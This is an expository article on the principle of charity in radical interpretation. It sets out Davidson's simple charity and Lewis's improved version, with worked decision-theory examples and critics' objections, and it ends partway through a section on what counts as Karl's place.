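# The Principle of Charity and Lewis's Improved Version: Ascribing Beliefs to Other Agents

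## The problem of interpreting an agent from scratch

The principle of charity is a rule for working out what another agent believes and wants. In its simplest form, the interpreter ascribes beliefs that are mostly true and desires that are mostly good, as the interpreter judges them. Philosophers of language took up the rule in the second half of the twentieth century to explain how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who starts with no dictionary and only the speakers' behaviour as evidence, and Donald Davidson developed the case under the name "radical interpretation". In 1974 David Lewis gave the problem a more general form and proposed an improved version of charity, in which the interpreter ascribes the beliefs she would have held in the agent's place, including the mistaken ones.

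Interpreters need a rule like the principle of charity because they can't observe beliefs directly. A man who walks to the window may think it is raining and want to make sure, or he may be expecting a friend, and his walk looks the same either way.

### Karl and the four boxes

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, invents a subject, Karl, and an interpreter who wants to know what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. She starts out knowing none of this, but she knows everything about Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what forces he exerts, what light and sound reach and leave him, and the same kinds of facts about every part of him, down to the charges of his particles. These facts cover his past and present, and they include what causes what and what would have happened in other circumstances. None of them is described in mental terms. For example,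 she knows that Karl's fingers follow a certain path and press with a certain force, but not that he is signing a cheque, because signing a cheque involves intending something.

Lewis draws the problem as a diagram of four boxes. The physical facts fill one of them, and the task is to fill the others:

- Karl's beliefs and desires, as the interpreter would express them in her own language;
- Karl's beliefs and desires, as Karl would express them in his;
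- the meanings of Karl's sentences, above all the conditions under which each sentence is true.

Karl's attitudes have two boxes because an interpreter can know one description of a belief without knowing the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which Karl speaks German. An interpreter who knows no German might discover that Karl accepts the sentence "Der Schnee ist weiss" without knowing what it is about. She might also discover, from the white coat he puts on to hunt in winter, that he believes snow is white, without knowing which of his sentences expresses that belief. The box of meanings connects the two descriptions, because once she knows that the German sentence is true just when snow is white, she can infer either one from the other.

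Davidson took as given which sentences a speaker holds true, and asked how to work out from this both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes. Stalnaker notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. Lewis treats Davidson's question as one part of his own, but he cannot start from the sentences Karl holds true, since holding a sentence true is already a state of mind.

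### A question about what fixes what

There are facts about what Karl believes, and Lewis asks, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He warns against reading this as a detective's or anthropologist's problem of how to find out what Karl believes.

Lewis wants to find the constraints by which the physical facts about Karl settle the facts about his mind, roughly as the rules of chess and the arrangement of the pieces settle whether White is in checkmate. A spectator may miss the checkmate or have a bad view of the board, but that does not affect whether it is checkmate. The interpreter who knows every physical fact dramatizes Lewis's question, and he says that we can do without her. Real investigators have little of her data and limited time and memory. Those are serious difficulties for them, but they are irrelevant to what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and not another.

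The question comes with a presupposition, which Lewis states openly and does not defend in the paper. There could not be two Karls exactly alike in every physical respect who differed in what they believe, desire or mean. He calls this a minimal materialism, and it is weaker than it may look. If astral bodies exist, their physics goes into the box of physical facts along with everything else. Nor does it follow that anyone could state the facts about Karl's mind in the vocabulary of physics. The presupposition does rule out a hidden mental fact that breaks ties. If the physical facts and the constraints leave two interpretations of Karl equally good, then both are equally correct, and they are equally correct for his physical double too. Philosophers call this situation indeterminacy. (Lewis later widened the question from Karl alone to Karl's kind, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*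 (1983).)

### Where the rules get their authority

The constraints on interpreting Karl can't be a matter of choice, as the rules of chess are, or an interpreter could pick whichever ones gave the interpretation she preferred. Lewis finds them in folk psychology, the shared and largely unspoken theory that everyone already uses to explain people through their beliefs and desires.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to explain how a theory like that could fix what Karl's beliefs are. A detective tells the people gathered at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way before, and the detective never defines them, but by the end everyone understands them. "X" refers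 to whoever did the things that X does in the story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard are the only three people who fit, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard. If nobody comes close to fitting, the names refer to nobody. If the detective makes a small mistake, such as saying 11:17 when the truth was 11:37, the names still refer to the people who nearly fit.

Lewis suggests that "belief", "desire" and "pain" work like the detective's letters. Here the story consists of platitudes about minds that everyone knows and knows everyone else to know. They are about what typically causes a mental state and what it typically causes: someone in such-and-such mental states who receives such-and-such stimulation tends to enter certain further states and move in certain ways. Belief is whatever state has the causes and effects that most of these platitudes attribute to belief.

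The rules for interpreting Karl therefore have two roles, which Lewis separates. They define belief, desire and meaning, so a set of states counts as Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the rules. They also support the empirical claim that almost every human being has states which conform, a claim so well confirmed that people hardly notice making it. Karl could turn out to be an exception, with no beliefs at all, just as the detective's names could turn out to name no one. But he could not have a full set of beliefs and desires that bore no relation to what he sees or does, because states like that would not be beliefs and desires. For the same reason, Lewis keeps specialist science out of the rules. A definition built on laboratory findings would define something other than belief as everyone understands it.

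Ravenscroft (1997), in *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, objects that Lewis relies on facts he never checked. What ordinary people believe about minds is a matter for research, and Ravenscroft finds no evidence that Lewis did any. A philosopher's sense of what "everyone knows" is also likely to follow his own theory. People might, for instance, think of pain first as a feeling and connect it only loosely with causes and effects. Lewis had already conceded in 1972 that he had not tested his hypothesis, and in *Reduction of Mind* (1994) he compared folk psychology to grammar, which speakers follow without being able to recite it. On that view, collecting platitudes is not enough to reveal the theory. The comparison makes it more believable that people share a theory they have never stated, but harder to show that any given principle belongs to it. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*,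 quotes a letter in which Lewis gives the test that a person should be able to recognise the principle, once someone has explained it, as something he believed all along.

The objection seems weaker for belief and desire than for pain, because hardly anyone denies that what people want is related to what they do. The objection has more force against exact formulations, and there is plenty of room to disagree about how much error or good sense an interpreter should expect from Karl.

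### The six principles

Lewis proposes six constraints. Each concerns one of the boxes or the relations between them.

| Principle | What a correct interpretation of Karl must look like |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, given the life he has led. |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behaviour. |
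| Truthfulness | Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully in his language. |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules yields the meanings of Karl's sentences. |
| Manifestation | Karl's dispositions to speak normally reveal what he believes, in his own words. |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether his language or the interpreter's expresses them. |

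Lewis says that his principles overlap, that some may be redundant given the others, and that he may have missed important ones. Karl need only fit them for the most part. Lewis prefers to settle Karl's beliefs and desires first, by Charity and Rationalization, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and only then to use Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what Karl's words mean.

### Beliefs and desires as numbers

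Karl can be nearly sure of something or half inclined to doubt it. Lewis therefore describes Karl's attitudes with the tools of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly Karl believes something. Degrees of belief behave like probabilities, so if his degree of belief in rain today is 0.2, his degree of belief in a dry day is 0.8. A utility is a number that measures how strongly he wants an outcome. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

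Suppose Karl is at his front door, deciding whether to take an umbrella. A dry day without the umbrella has a utility of 10 for him, and a dry day spent carrying it has 8. A wet day with the umbrella has 6, and a wet day without it 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by Karl's degree of belief that the outcome will come about if he performs the act. Taking the umbrella does not affect the weather, so with a degree of belief of 0.2 in rain the sums are:

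- taking the umbrella: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.6
- leaving it: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, and an agent who maximizes expected utility leaves it behind.

Then Karl looks up and sees dark clouds. The standard rule for revising degrees of belief on new evidence is conditionalization. The agent discards every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the rest in proportion, so that they again add up to 1. As a formula:

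new degree of belief in rain = (old degree of belief in rain with dark clouds) ÷ (old degree of belief in dark clouds)

Suppose Karl had earlier given 0.18 to rain with dark clouds and 0.12 to dark clouds without rain. So his degree of belief in dark clouds was 0.30, and his new degree of belief in rain is 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 0.6. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, compared with 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it. Karl therefore takes the umbrella, although his wants haven't changed.

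The interpreter has to work in the other direction, from physical facts that include the light from the clouds and the arm reaching for the umbrella, but not the 0.6 or the 10. She can learn rather little from the arm's movement alone. Even if she knew Karl's utilities, she could not work out his exact degree of belief in rain, because taking the umbrella would be the better act at any degree above 0.25.

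Lewis thought decision theory belonged in a common-sense theory of persons, even though few people have ever calculated an expected utility. Without the frills, he saw it as a systematic statement of things everyone accepts, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. He did not suppose that anyone has a complete set of probabilities and utilities in their head. Elliott collects passages from Lewis's letters and later papers that describe the mathematics as an ideal real people only approximate. Elliott argues that, on Lewis's understanding of folk psychology, people are approximately rational and sometimes make mistakes.

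### Two meanings of "charity"

Many readers will know the principle of charity from debating or a critical thinking course, as advice to choose a strong reading of an opponent's argument when several are possible. Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, quotes Michael Scriven's classic statement that critics should look for the best interpretation of a text and not waste time on easy attacks. The recent fashion for "steelmanning", or answering the strongest version of an opposing view, rests on the same idea. Govier's own example is a newspaper columnist who wrote that every totalitarian regime seeks dominion over its neighbours. A charitable critic would read "every" as "most", so that a single counterexample would not refute the claim.

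The two principles share a name and a general trust in other people's good sense, but they apply in different situations. In *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, Stevens (2021) points out that people who argue with each other already share a language and a great many background beliefs. They disagree about the claim in dispute, and the debating rule tells a critic to suppose that her opponent has decent reasons for his view, not that he is right. Karl's interpreter shares no language with him, and she needs charity to ascribe any beliefs or meanings to him at all.

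The two principles also have different justifications. Writers on argument defend the debating rule as fair to the opponent, prudent, or helpful in finding the truth, and a critic who ignores it is being unfair or wasting her time. Lewis's Charity is part of what makes an ascription of belief correct, so an interpreter who ignores it is liable to ascribe the wrong beliefs to Karl.

Strengthening someone's argument can conflict with working out what he believes. Suppose Karl says that the ice on the lake will hold him because it held him last week. A generous opponent might supply the missing premise that the weather has stayed below freezing since then. An interpreter may add that premise to Karl's beliefs only if his history and behavior support it. If Karl has spent the week indoors and never thinks about the weather, she should not ascribe the stronger argument to him.

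## Simple charity: ascribing beliefs that are true

The phrase "principle of charity" entered the philosophy of language in 1959 as a rule about names. N. L. Wilson wanted to know how a name comes to refer to one person rather than another, and he imagined a man called Charles who uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, retells the example. Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. An interpreter who understands all of Charles's other words, but knows no Roman history, examines every individual in the universe. She finds nobody who fits all five sentences, because Boudica's husband was not the man who fits the other four. Under Wilson's rule, she picks whoever makes the largest number of Charles's statements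 true. "Caesar" therefore refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles has a false belief about whom Caesar married.

Wilson gave no direct argument for the rule. Siantonas suggests on his behalf that Charles's sentences can be treated as an implicit definition of the name, much as the detective's story defines "X", "Y" and "Z" in Lewis's example. The rule depends only on how many of Charles's statements are true, not on how he came by them. He might have memorized eight sentences about Caesar at school, half of them false, and then by luck forgotten most of the false ones.

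Unlike Wilson's interpreter, who already understands nearly the whole language, Quine's translator in *Word and Object* (1960) understands none of it. She hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and guesses that it means "Lo, a rabbit". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of another rabbit and then an owl, and noting whether he assents. Quine brings in charity when she reaches logical words. If she translates a word as "and" but finds that speakers accept sentences joined by it while rejecting one of the halves, either they reason very badly or the word means something more like "or". Quine writes that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation", and cites Wilson in a footnote.

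Quine, then, treated charity as a judgement of probability and a check on translations reached by other means. It was a reason to doubt translations that ascribed absurd beliefs to a community, but a false theory of the heavens need not be absurd.

Davidson applied the rule much more broadly, to whole languages and to everything their speakers believe, and he argued that no interpreter could do without it. He writes in *Mental Events* that an interpreter will try to find the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards (quoted in Thorpe 2017, *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*). This is simple charity. Davidson's main argument for it, in papers from 1973 and 1974, starts from a problem about evidence.

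### The circle of belief and meaning

Suppose Karl says "Es regnet", and an interpreter who knows no German can tell that he sincerely holds the sentence true. He does so because of what the sentence means and what he believes. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls holding a sentence true "the vector of two forces". If the sentence means that it is raining, Karl believes that it is raining, but if it means that the sky is grey, he believes that instead. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but she knows neither.

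She is like someone who has to solve x + y = 10. Countless pairs of numbers work, but once x is fixed at 4, y has to be 6. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, similarly describe charity as holding belief constant and solving for meaning. The interpreter assumes that what Karl believes about his surroundings is mostly true. Since she can see those surroundings too, she has a fair idea of what he believes before she understands a word he says.

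She can then compare possible meanings of "Es regnet" by watching when Karl accepts the sentence and when he rejects it. The table shows whether he would be right or wrong on four occasions under each of three translations.

| What the interpreter observes | Karl's response | "The sky is grey" | "The window is wet" | "It is raining" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain from a grey sky, wet window | accepts | right | right | right |
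| Rain in bright sunshine, wet window | accepts | wrong | right | right |
| Grey sky, no rain, dry window | rejects | wrong | right | right |
| Clear sky, sprinkler wetting the window | rejects | right | wrong | right |

Karl is right twice on the first translation, three times on the second and every time on the third, so charity favours the third. The interpreter now has a meaning for the sentence and a belief to ascribe to Karl whenever he accepts it.

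The method allows for speakers being wrong. Siantonas adds a second speaker, who stands some way from a window on a cloudy day, sees condensation running down the glass and says "Es regnet". It is dry outside, and the man beside the window contradicts him. Since the second speaker could see the water but not the street, it is simpler to say that he has a false belief about the weather than to look for a new meaning that makes both men right.

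People do the same thing in their own language. In an example of Davidson's, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, Davidson thinks it more plausible that he uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you than that he has mistaken a ketch for a yawl. In fog, a mistake would presumably be more plausible.

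Sentences like "Es regnet" only get the interpreter started, because most of what people hold true does not vary with the weather or with what is in front of them. In Thorpe's account of the method, the interpreter then works out what individual words contribute to the sentences she has translated, and uses the results to translate sentences such as "Rabbits are animals", which Karl accepts on any occasion. She also expects his beliefs to be coherent with one another, which sometimes leads her to revise an early translation or to count as an error something she had taken for a true belief. Lewis thought this procedure had the order wrong, because he wanted to settle beliefs and desires before meanings.

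### Is charity optional?

Davidson writes that charity "is forced on us" whether we like it or not. He reasons that an interpreter cannot begin without assuming a great deal about what the speaker believes. She can't discover his beliefs first, because that would require understanding his words, so she has to start by assuming that they broadly agree. It makes no sense to object that this assumption might lead her into massive error, because until she has matched his sentences with hers, she has nothing to be mistaken about.

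This argument shows that the interpreter needs some assumption about Karl's beliefs, but not that she has to assume they are true. A perverse interpreter could hold belief constant by assuming that Karl is always wrong. From the same four observations, she would conclude that "Es regnet" means that it is not raining. The rest of Karl's behaviour counts against her interpretation, since he puts up his umbrella on just those occasions when, according to her, he thinks the day is dry. Davidson had this kind of test in mind, and Thorpe points to *Thought and Talk* (1975), where Davidson says that an interpretation must in the end help to make sense of what the speaker does. A more serious alternative is to assume that Karl believes what his evidence supports, whether or not it is true. That would also break the circle, and it would leave him more room for error.

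Davidson's second argument is that someone can have a false belief about a thing only if they also have true beliefs about it. In a passage Båve quotes in *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*, Davidson imagines a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. When questioned, the man explains that it is roundish and wrinkled, its juice tastes pleasant, it costs a dime, and he squeezes two or three for breakfast. After enough of these answers, it becomes clear that he is talking about an orange. Someone can be wrong about where a hippopotamus is, but if none of his other beliefs about the thing are true of hippopotamuses, it is hard to see why his belief should be about a hippopotamus.

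Philosophers disagree about how much someone must get right about a thing to have false beliefs about it. Colin McGinn replied to Davidson in 1977 with the example of ancient people who took the stars for holes in the dome of the sky that let through light from outside. They were wrong about what stars are and where the light comes from, yet they plainly had beliefs about the stars. In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson went so far as to doubt whether anyone had ever really believed that the earth is flat. Siantonas finds this hard to accept and points out that Aristotle argued against philosophers who held exactly that view. It was not a foolish view before people had compared the stars visible from distant places.

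Davidson's defenders can answer that McGinn's ancients had plenty of true beliefs about stars, such as that they come out at night and look small. Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, stresses that the shared background Davidson meant consists largely of trivialities about things like cats and tables. That seems a fair answer, but it supports only the more modest conclusion that a person needs some true beliefs about stars to have any beliefs about them, not that most of his beliefs about them must be true. The hippopotamus case is also unusually easy. As Båve observes, "orange" is a better translation there because it makes nearly everything the man says true. No other translation would do the same for the ancients.

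### The omniscient interpreter

Suppose that charity is compulsory after all, so that any interpreter who understands Karl will find that he mostly agrees with her. They could both still be wrong. Thorpe imagines two brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each would find the other sensible and well informed, and nearly everything they agreed on would be false.

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson seemed to argue against this possibility. Most readers have interpreted his argument as follows.

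1. An omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what makes Karl accept each of his sentences, could interpret Karl by the ordinary method.
2. Anyone who uses that method finds that the speaker's beliefs mostly agree with their own.
3. The omniscient interpreter's own beliefs are all true.
4. Therefore most of Karl's beliefs are true.

Kirk Ludwig and others objected that the argument works equally well in reverse. If an interpreter who had only false beliefs about the world could interpret Karl by the same method, he too would find that Karl mostly agreed with him, and it would follow that most of Karl's beliefs were false. To prefer the omniscient interpreter to this one, we must already have some reason to think that people are not massively mistaken, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Davidson later said in conversation that he wished he had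 never mentioned the omniscient interpreter, according to a report that Thorpe cites.

Thorpe thinks Davidson never needed the omniscient interpreter. On Thorpe's reading, the method of interpretation requires the interpreter to ascribe beliefs that are true, and agreement with her is not enough. When a Portuguese speaker says "lá se vai um gato" as a cat goes by, the interpreter has to explain why cats cause the speaker to say this. If the interpreter has false beliefs about what is in front of the speaker, she will explain something that never happened, like a historian misinformed about the events he describes. So two wired-up brains that agree with each other have not interpreted each other correctly. Thorpe adds that if agreement were enough, the omniscient interpreter and a wholly ignorant one would both be right about the same speaker, who would then both believe and not believe that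 she has hands.

This argument is better than the one with the omniscient interpreter, but it depends on a large premise, Davidson's view that Karl believes whatever a fully informed interpreter would conclude he believes (interpretationism). Thorpe sets out what follows from this premise without trying to defend it.

### McGinn and the brain in the vat

Sceptics have long asked how anyone can know that the world is roughly as it seems. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) argues that if Davidson were right about charity, this question would not even arise. He regards that as absurd and concludes that interpretation does not require charity.

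McGinn's main case, as Siantonas describes it, is a brain in a vat with a device that turns its activity into speech. Whenever an electrode sends a certain voltage into the part of the brain that handles vision, the brain says "There is a round red thing before me", though no round red thing is ever there. An interpreter who follows Davidson looks for the condition that regularly goes with the sentence and finds the voltage. She concludes that the sentence is about the voltage and is therefore true. Suppose the brain has a twin in an ordinary human head, with the same neurons firing, who says the same words about a tomato. She would interpret the twin as believing something quite different. McGinn accepts that a thinker's surroundings have some influence on what his thoughts are about, but not that the state of his brain matters so little.

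McGinn's own interpreter would first study the subject's perceptual system to learn how things look and feel to it, and then assume that the subject generally trusts its experiences. On this interpretation, the brain in the vat falsely believes that there is a round red thing in front of it.

The best reply is that Davidson's conclusion is less extravagant than it sounds. Thorpe notes that it rules out being a brain in a vat with mostly false beliefs, but not being one with mostly true beliefs about its peculiar surroundings, or with no beliefs at all. If only electrodes have ever prompted the brain's thoughts, it is unclear what could make them thoughts about tomatoes. Thorpe also doubts that an interpreter could begin with the speaker's experience. The interpreter can observe that there is a cat in front of the speaker, but not that there seems to him to be one. This second objection is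 weaker against Lewis's interpreter, who knows every physical fact about Karl's brain, although she would still need a rule for matching physical states to experiences.

Even if the reply succeeds, the sceptic can still object. Suppose a surgeon removed Karl's brain last night and connected it to the electrodes. Karl learned his words among real tomatoes and real rain, so it is natural to say that he still means the same things by them. This morning he thinks he is eating breakfast in a sunny kitchen, and he is wrong about nearly everything going on around him. Most of his older beliefs are still true, so he is not a counterexample to Davidson. But his case shows that the reply does not prove to someone that she is in her kitchen.

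### What "maximize agreement" gets wrong

In his 1973 paper, also called *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson told the interpreter to "maximize agreement" by making speakers right as often as possible. The interpreter can't do this by counting beliefs. If Karl believes that it is raining, he may also believe that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining within a thousand miles of him, that it is raining within a thousand and one, and so on without end. There is no obvious way to say what proportion of an endless list is true.

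Dresner reports that Davidson answered this in 1999 by conceding that talk of maximizing is loose and saying that it gets its content from particular cases. An interpreter can tell which of two readings is more charitable without counting anyone's beliefs. For example, in the observations of Karl and the rain, the reading "it is raining" makes him right whenever either rival reading does, and on other occasions too. The answer helps less when each of two readings makes him right about some things and wrong about others, because the interpreter then has to decide which truths matter more.

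Maximizing truth can also make interpretation pointless. Båve points out that if nothing else mattered, an interpreter could take every sentence to mean that 1 = 1. Everything Karl asserted would then be true, but none of it would be about the weather. Båve adds that requiring a simple and learnable interpretation would not exclude this one, since it is about as simple and learnable as an interpretation can be.

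Simple charity also goes wrong when it credits a speaker with a truth he could not have known. Richard Grandy gave an example in 1973, which Siantonas repeats. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man is not a philosopher, but there is a philosopher with a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. Paul is clearly talking about the man in front of him, and is wrong. But an interpreter who aimed only to make his statement true would say he was talking about the man in the garden. Under Grandy's own principle of humanity, she would instead ask what she would have thought in Paul's position.

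For the same reason, an interpreter who follows simple charity can credit people with knowledge they don't have. Suppose a coin lies heads up under a cup, and Karl has not looked. Nothing he does conflicts with believing it is heads, so an interpreter trying to ascribe as many true beliefs as possible would ascribe that belief to him. If the coin had been tails up, she would have ascribed the belief that it is tails, although nothing about Karl would have been different.

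### Explicable error

The philosopher Jackman argues that most of the usual objections to charity misrepresent it, and Davidson's wording partly supports him. Siantonas notes that Davidson moved from "maximize" to "optimize" within the 1973 paper, where he also mentions "intelligible error". In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson says the best interpretation "optimizes agreement", and he twice allows for "explicable error". The interpreter starts by treating Karl's sentences as true when he holds them true, and continues as far as she can, subject to simplicity, guesses about the effects of social conditioning, and common-sense and scientific knowledge of the mistakes people make. Davidson says the purpose is to make meaningful disagreement possible, and that the method could not eliminate disagreement.

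Davidson also came to regret the name "charity." In an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, he called it a misnomer because the principle is a condition of understanding people at all and has nothing to do with being kind to them. He said you have to see other people as sharing a world with you and as logical like you, up to a point. He did not say what share of their beliefs had to be true.

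Allowing for explicable error handles Paul's case, since it is easy to be wrong about a stranger's profession. It is less clear that it handles the case of Karl and the coin, because Karl is ignorant rather than mistaken. An interpreter looking for understandable mistakes could still ascribe to him true beliefs that he had no way of acquiring. Siantonas thinks Davidson still made sense of people mainly by ascribing true beliefs to them, though with certain precautions. Davidson also left the interpreter to decide from her general knowledge which errors are explicable. In 1974, Lewis proposed that she ask which errors she would have made herself if she had lived Karl's life.

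## Lewis's improved charity: ascribing the errors we would have made

In Richard Grandy's party case of 1973, Paul's sentence is true only if he is talking about the philosopher in the garden, whom he can't see. An interpreter who accepted that reading would expect Paul to head for the garden when he wants to talk about Kant, but he will walk up to the man in front of him. Nothing has happened to Paul that could have led him to think about the philosopher in the garden. It is therefore better to interpret him as having a false but understandable belief about the man in front of him.

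Under Grandy's rule for such cases, the principle of humanity, an interpreter models other people on herself and asks what she would think, want and say in their position. Siantonas traces the rule to Grandy's view that people translate one another mainly to predict behaviour. The interpreter could predict best if she knew exactly what someone believes and wants, but that is what she is trying to find out. She does know how her own beliefs and desires work together, so she uses them as a guide.

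Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. An interpreter who imagines herself at the wedding expects him to dance anyway. Suppose she instead translates him as wanting to dance with an abacus because he believes this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. She then has no idea what he will do and can't even tell whether he wants Leeds to win. Grandy thought that a translation is useless if it connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of".

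### From agreement to understandable error

A year later, Lewis stated a similar rule more exactly. He first requires that Karl believe what he ought to believe, and then asks what that is.

The crudest answer, which simple charity gives, is that Karl ought to believe what the interpreter believes. She needs no information about Karl to apply it, so she could fill in his opinions on swans, coins and the capital of Peru before learning any physical facts about him.

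Lewis thinks it is more charitable to take into account the life Karl has led. At the least, the interpreter should not ascribe to Karl any of her own beliefs that he has had no reason to share. This solves the case of the coin under the cup, since she no longer credits Karl with knowing how it lies.

If the interpreter only declines to ascribe a belief to Karl, she still does not know what he thinks instead. Lewis therefore has her also ascribe the mistakes she would have made with Karl's evidence and training. She would have made no mistake about the coin, so she gives Karl a degree of belief of 0.5 in heads, but she would have made a mistake in Paul's position, so she ascribes that mistake to him.

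### One method for two lives

To make "what we would have believed" more precise, Lewis uses the idea of an inductive method, a rule that takes a life history of evidence and returns a system of beliefs. He suggests that an interpretation of Karl is charitable if some single method M satisfies both of these conditions:

- M, given the interpreter's evidence, yields approximately the interpreter's beliefs.
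- M, given Karl's evidence, yields approximately the beliefs she ascribes to Karl.

Karl and the interpreter form beliefs by the same method, but that method can produce different beliefs in people who have lived different lives. They may therefore disagree about a great deal, as long as the differences between their lives explain the disagreement.

Lewis does not say in the paper what M looks like. Elliott concludes from Lewis's other writings that he had in mind something close to conditionalization, the rule Karl used to revise his opinion about rain when he saw dark clouds. Conditionalization starts from the degrees of belief a person has before any evidence, which philosophers call priors. Two people who conditionalize on the same evidence can end up with very different beliefs if their priors differ, for example if one of them started out nearly certain that the future will be unlike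 the past. As Elliott points out, Charity therefore also limits which priors an interpreter may ascribe to Karl.

### Twenty white swans

Suppose the shared method gives the claim "all swans are white" a prior of 1/2. It spreads the other half evenly over every possible proportion of white swans, so 30 per cent is as likely as 80 per cent, and it treats each swan a person sees as a random draw from the world's swans. Karl has seen 20 swans, all white.

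If all swans are white, Karl was certain to see 20 white ones. If some are not, the chance of his seeing 20 white ones depends on the proportion. It is about 12 per cent if nine swans in ten are white, and about one in a million if half of them are. Averaged over all the proportions, the chance is 1/21. (This is the integral of p²⁰ as p runs from 0 to 1.) Conditionalization then gives:

Karl's degree of belief = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/21) = 21/22, or about 0.95

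The interpreter has seen 99 white swans and a black one. The same method gives her a degree of belief of 0 that all swans are white, because a black swan can't turn up if they all are.

Under simple charity, she would ascribe her own credence of 0 to Karl. He would then be right about swans, even though nothing he has seen suggests that any are black. If she only left out the beliefs he has no reason to share, she would not ascribe the 0, but she would have no number to replace it. Under improved charity, she ascribes 0.95. Karl is close to certain of something false, as she would have been if she had seen only his swans.

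The method also implies that Karl's degree of belief that the next swan he meets will be white is 0.998, and that hers is 0.98. They nearly agree about the next swan, though they disagree completely about the generalization. Any two people probably agree about most things in this way, because they live among the same sort of things and gather the same sort of evidence. An interpreter who follows improved charity will therefore still find that Karl agrees with her about most ordinary matters. Simple charity aims for this agreement, whereas in improved charity it results from their similar lives and weakens where their lives differ.

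### Shared values and different desires

Lewis has a parallel rule for desires. It relies on basic intrinsic values, meaning the things a person wants for their own sake and not as a means to something else. There must be some single system of basic values V such that:

- V, combined with the interpreter's beliefs, yields approximately the interpreter's desires.
- V, combined with the beliefs she ascribes to Karl, yields approximately the desires she ascribes to Karl.

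The interpreter has to take Karl's beliefs into account because most desires depend on beliefs. Suppose the two of them have a dish of wild mushrooms in front of them. Both give a good meal a value of 10, going hungry a value of 4, and being poisoned a value of −90. The interpreter picked the mushrooms herself and is sure that they are safe, so eating them is worth 10 to her, and she wants to. Karl has just read a leaflet about a poisonous species that looks the same, and his degree of belief that these are poisonous is 0.2. For him, eating them is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−90) = −10, so he would much rather go hungry.

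With these values, anyone whose degree of belief that the dish is poisoned is above 0.06 will not eat it. An interpreter who ascribed her own desires to Karl would badly misinterpret him, and she would be just as wrong to conclude from his refusal that he does not care for good food.

Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, doubts that people share basic values even across neighbouring voting districts, let alone across societies, and cites the prevalence of xenophobia as evidence. If Piper is right, Lewis's version of charity would work mainly inside small, sheltered communities. Lewis's defenders could make the principle fit everyone by loosening what counts as a common system of values, but Piper replies that the principle would then not be worth stating. In Piper's view, the comforting thought that Karl is basically like us hides the differences that made him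 hard to interpret.

Voting is weaker evidence than Piper suggests. Two neighbours who both welcome jobs and dislike noise may vote differently on a new road because one expects it to bring jobs and the other expects noise. Lewis's rule allows for this. Conflicts over politics and religion are also more noticeable than agreement about food, warmth and the company of friends. Still, some disagreements, such as how much animal suffering matters, would presumably persist even if people agreed about the facts.

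The complaint about loosening is harder to answer. Lewis mentions that Karl may have learned to like raw eel. If eating raw eel is one of Karl's basic values, he and the interpreter have different values, but if the basic value is eating things that taste good, they share it, and eel merely tastes good to him. An interpreter can nearly always find common values by describing them more abstractly, up to something like "wants whatever appeals to him", which would fit any Karl. Lewis does not say how abstract a basic value may be.

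Piper also argues that Lewis is not entitled to speak of intrinsic values, because on his view things get their value from people's desires, and an intrinsically valuable thing would have its value independently of those desires. This objection seems to use "intrinsic" in a different sense from Lewis's. He needs only the distinction between wanting something as an end and wanting it as a means, and a person can want warmth as an end whether or not it would be valuable if nobody wanted it.

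### What belongs to Karl's place

"What we would have believed in his place" is unclear unless we specify which of her own characteristics the interpreter keeps when she imagines herself in Karl's place. Lewis speaks of Karl's "life history of evidence and training", but mentions only evidence when he states the common method.

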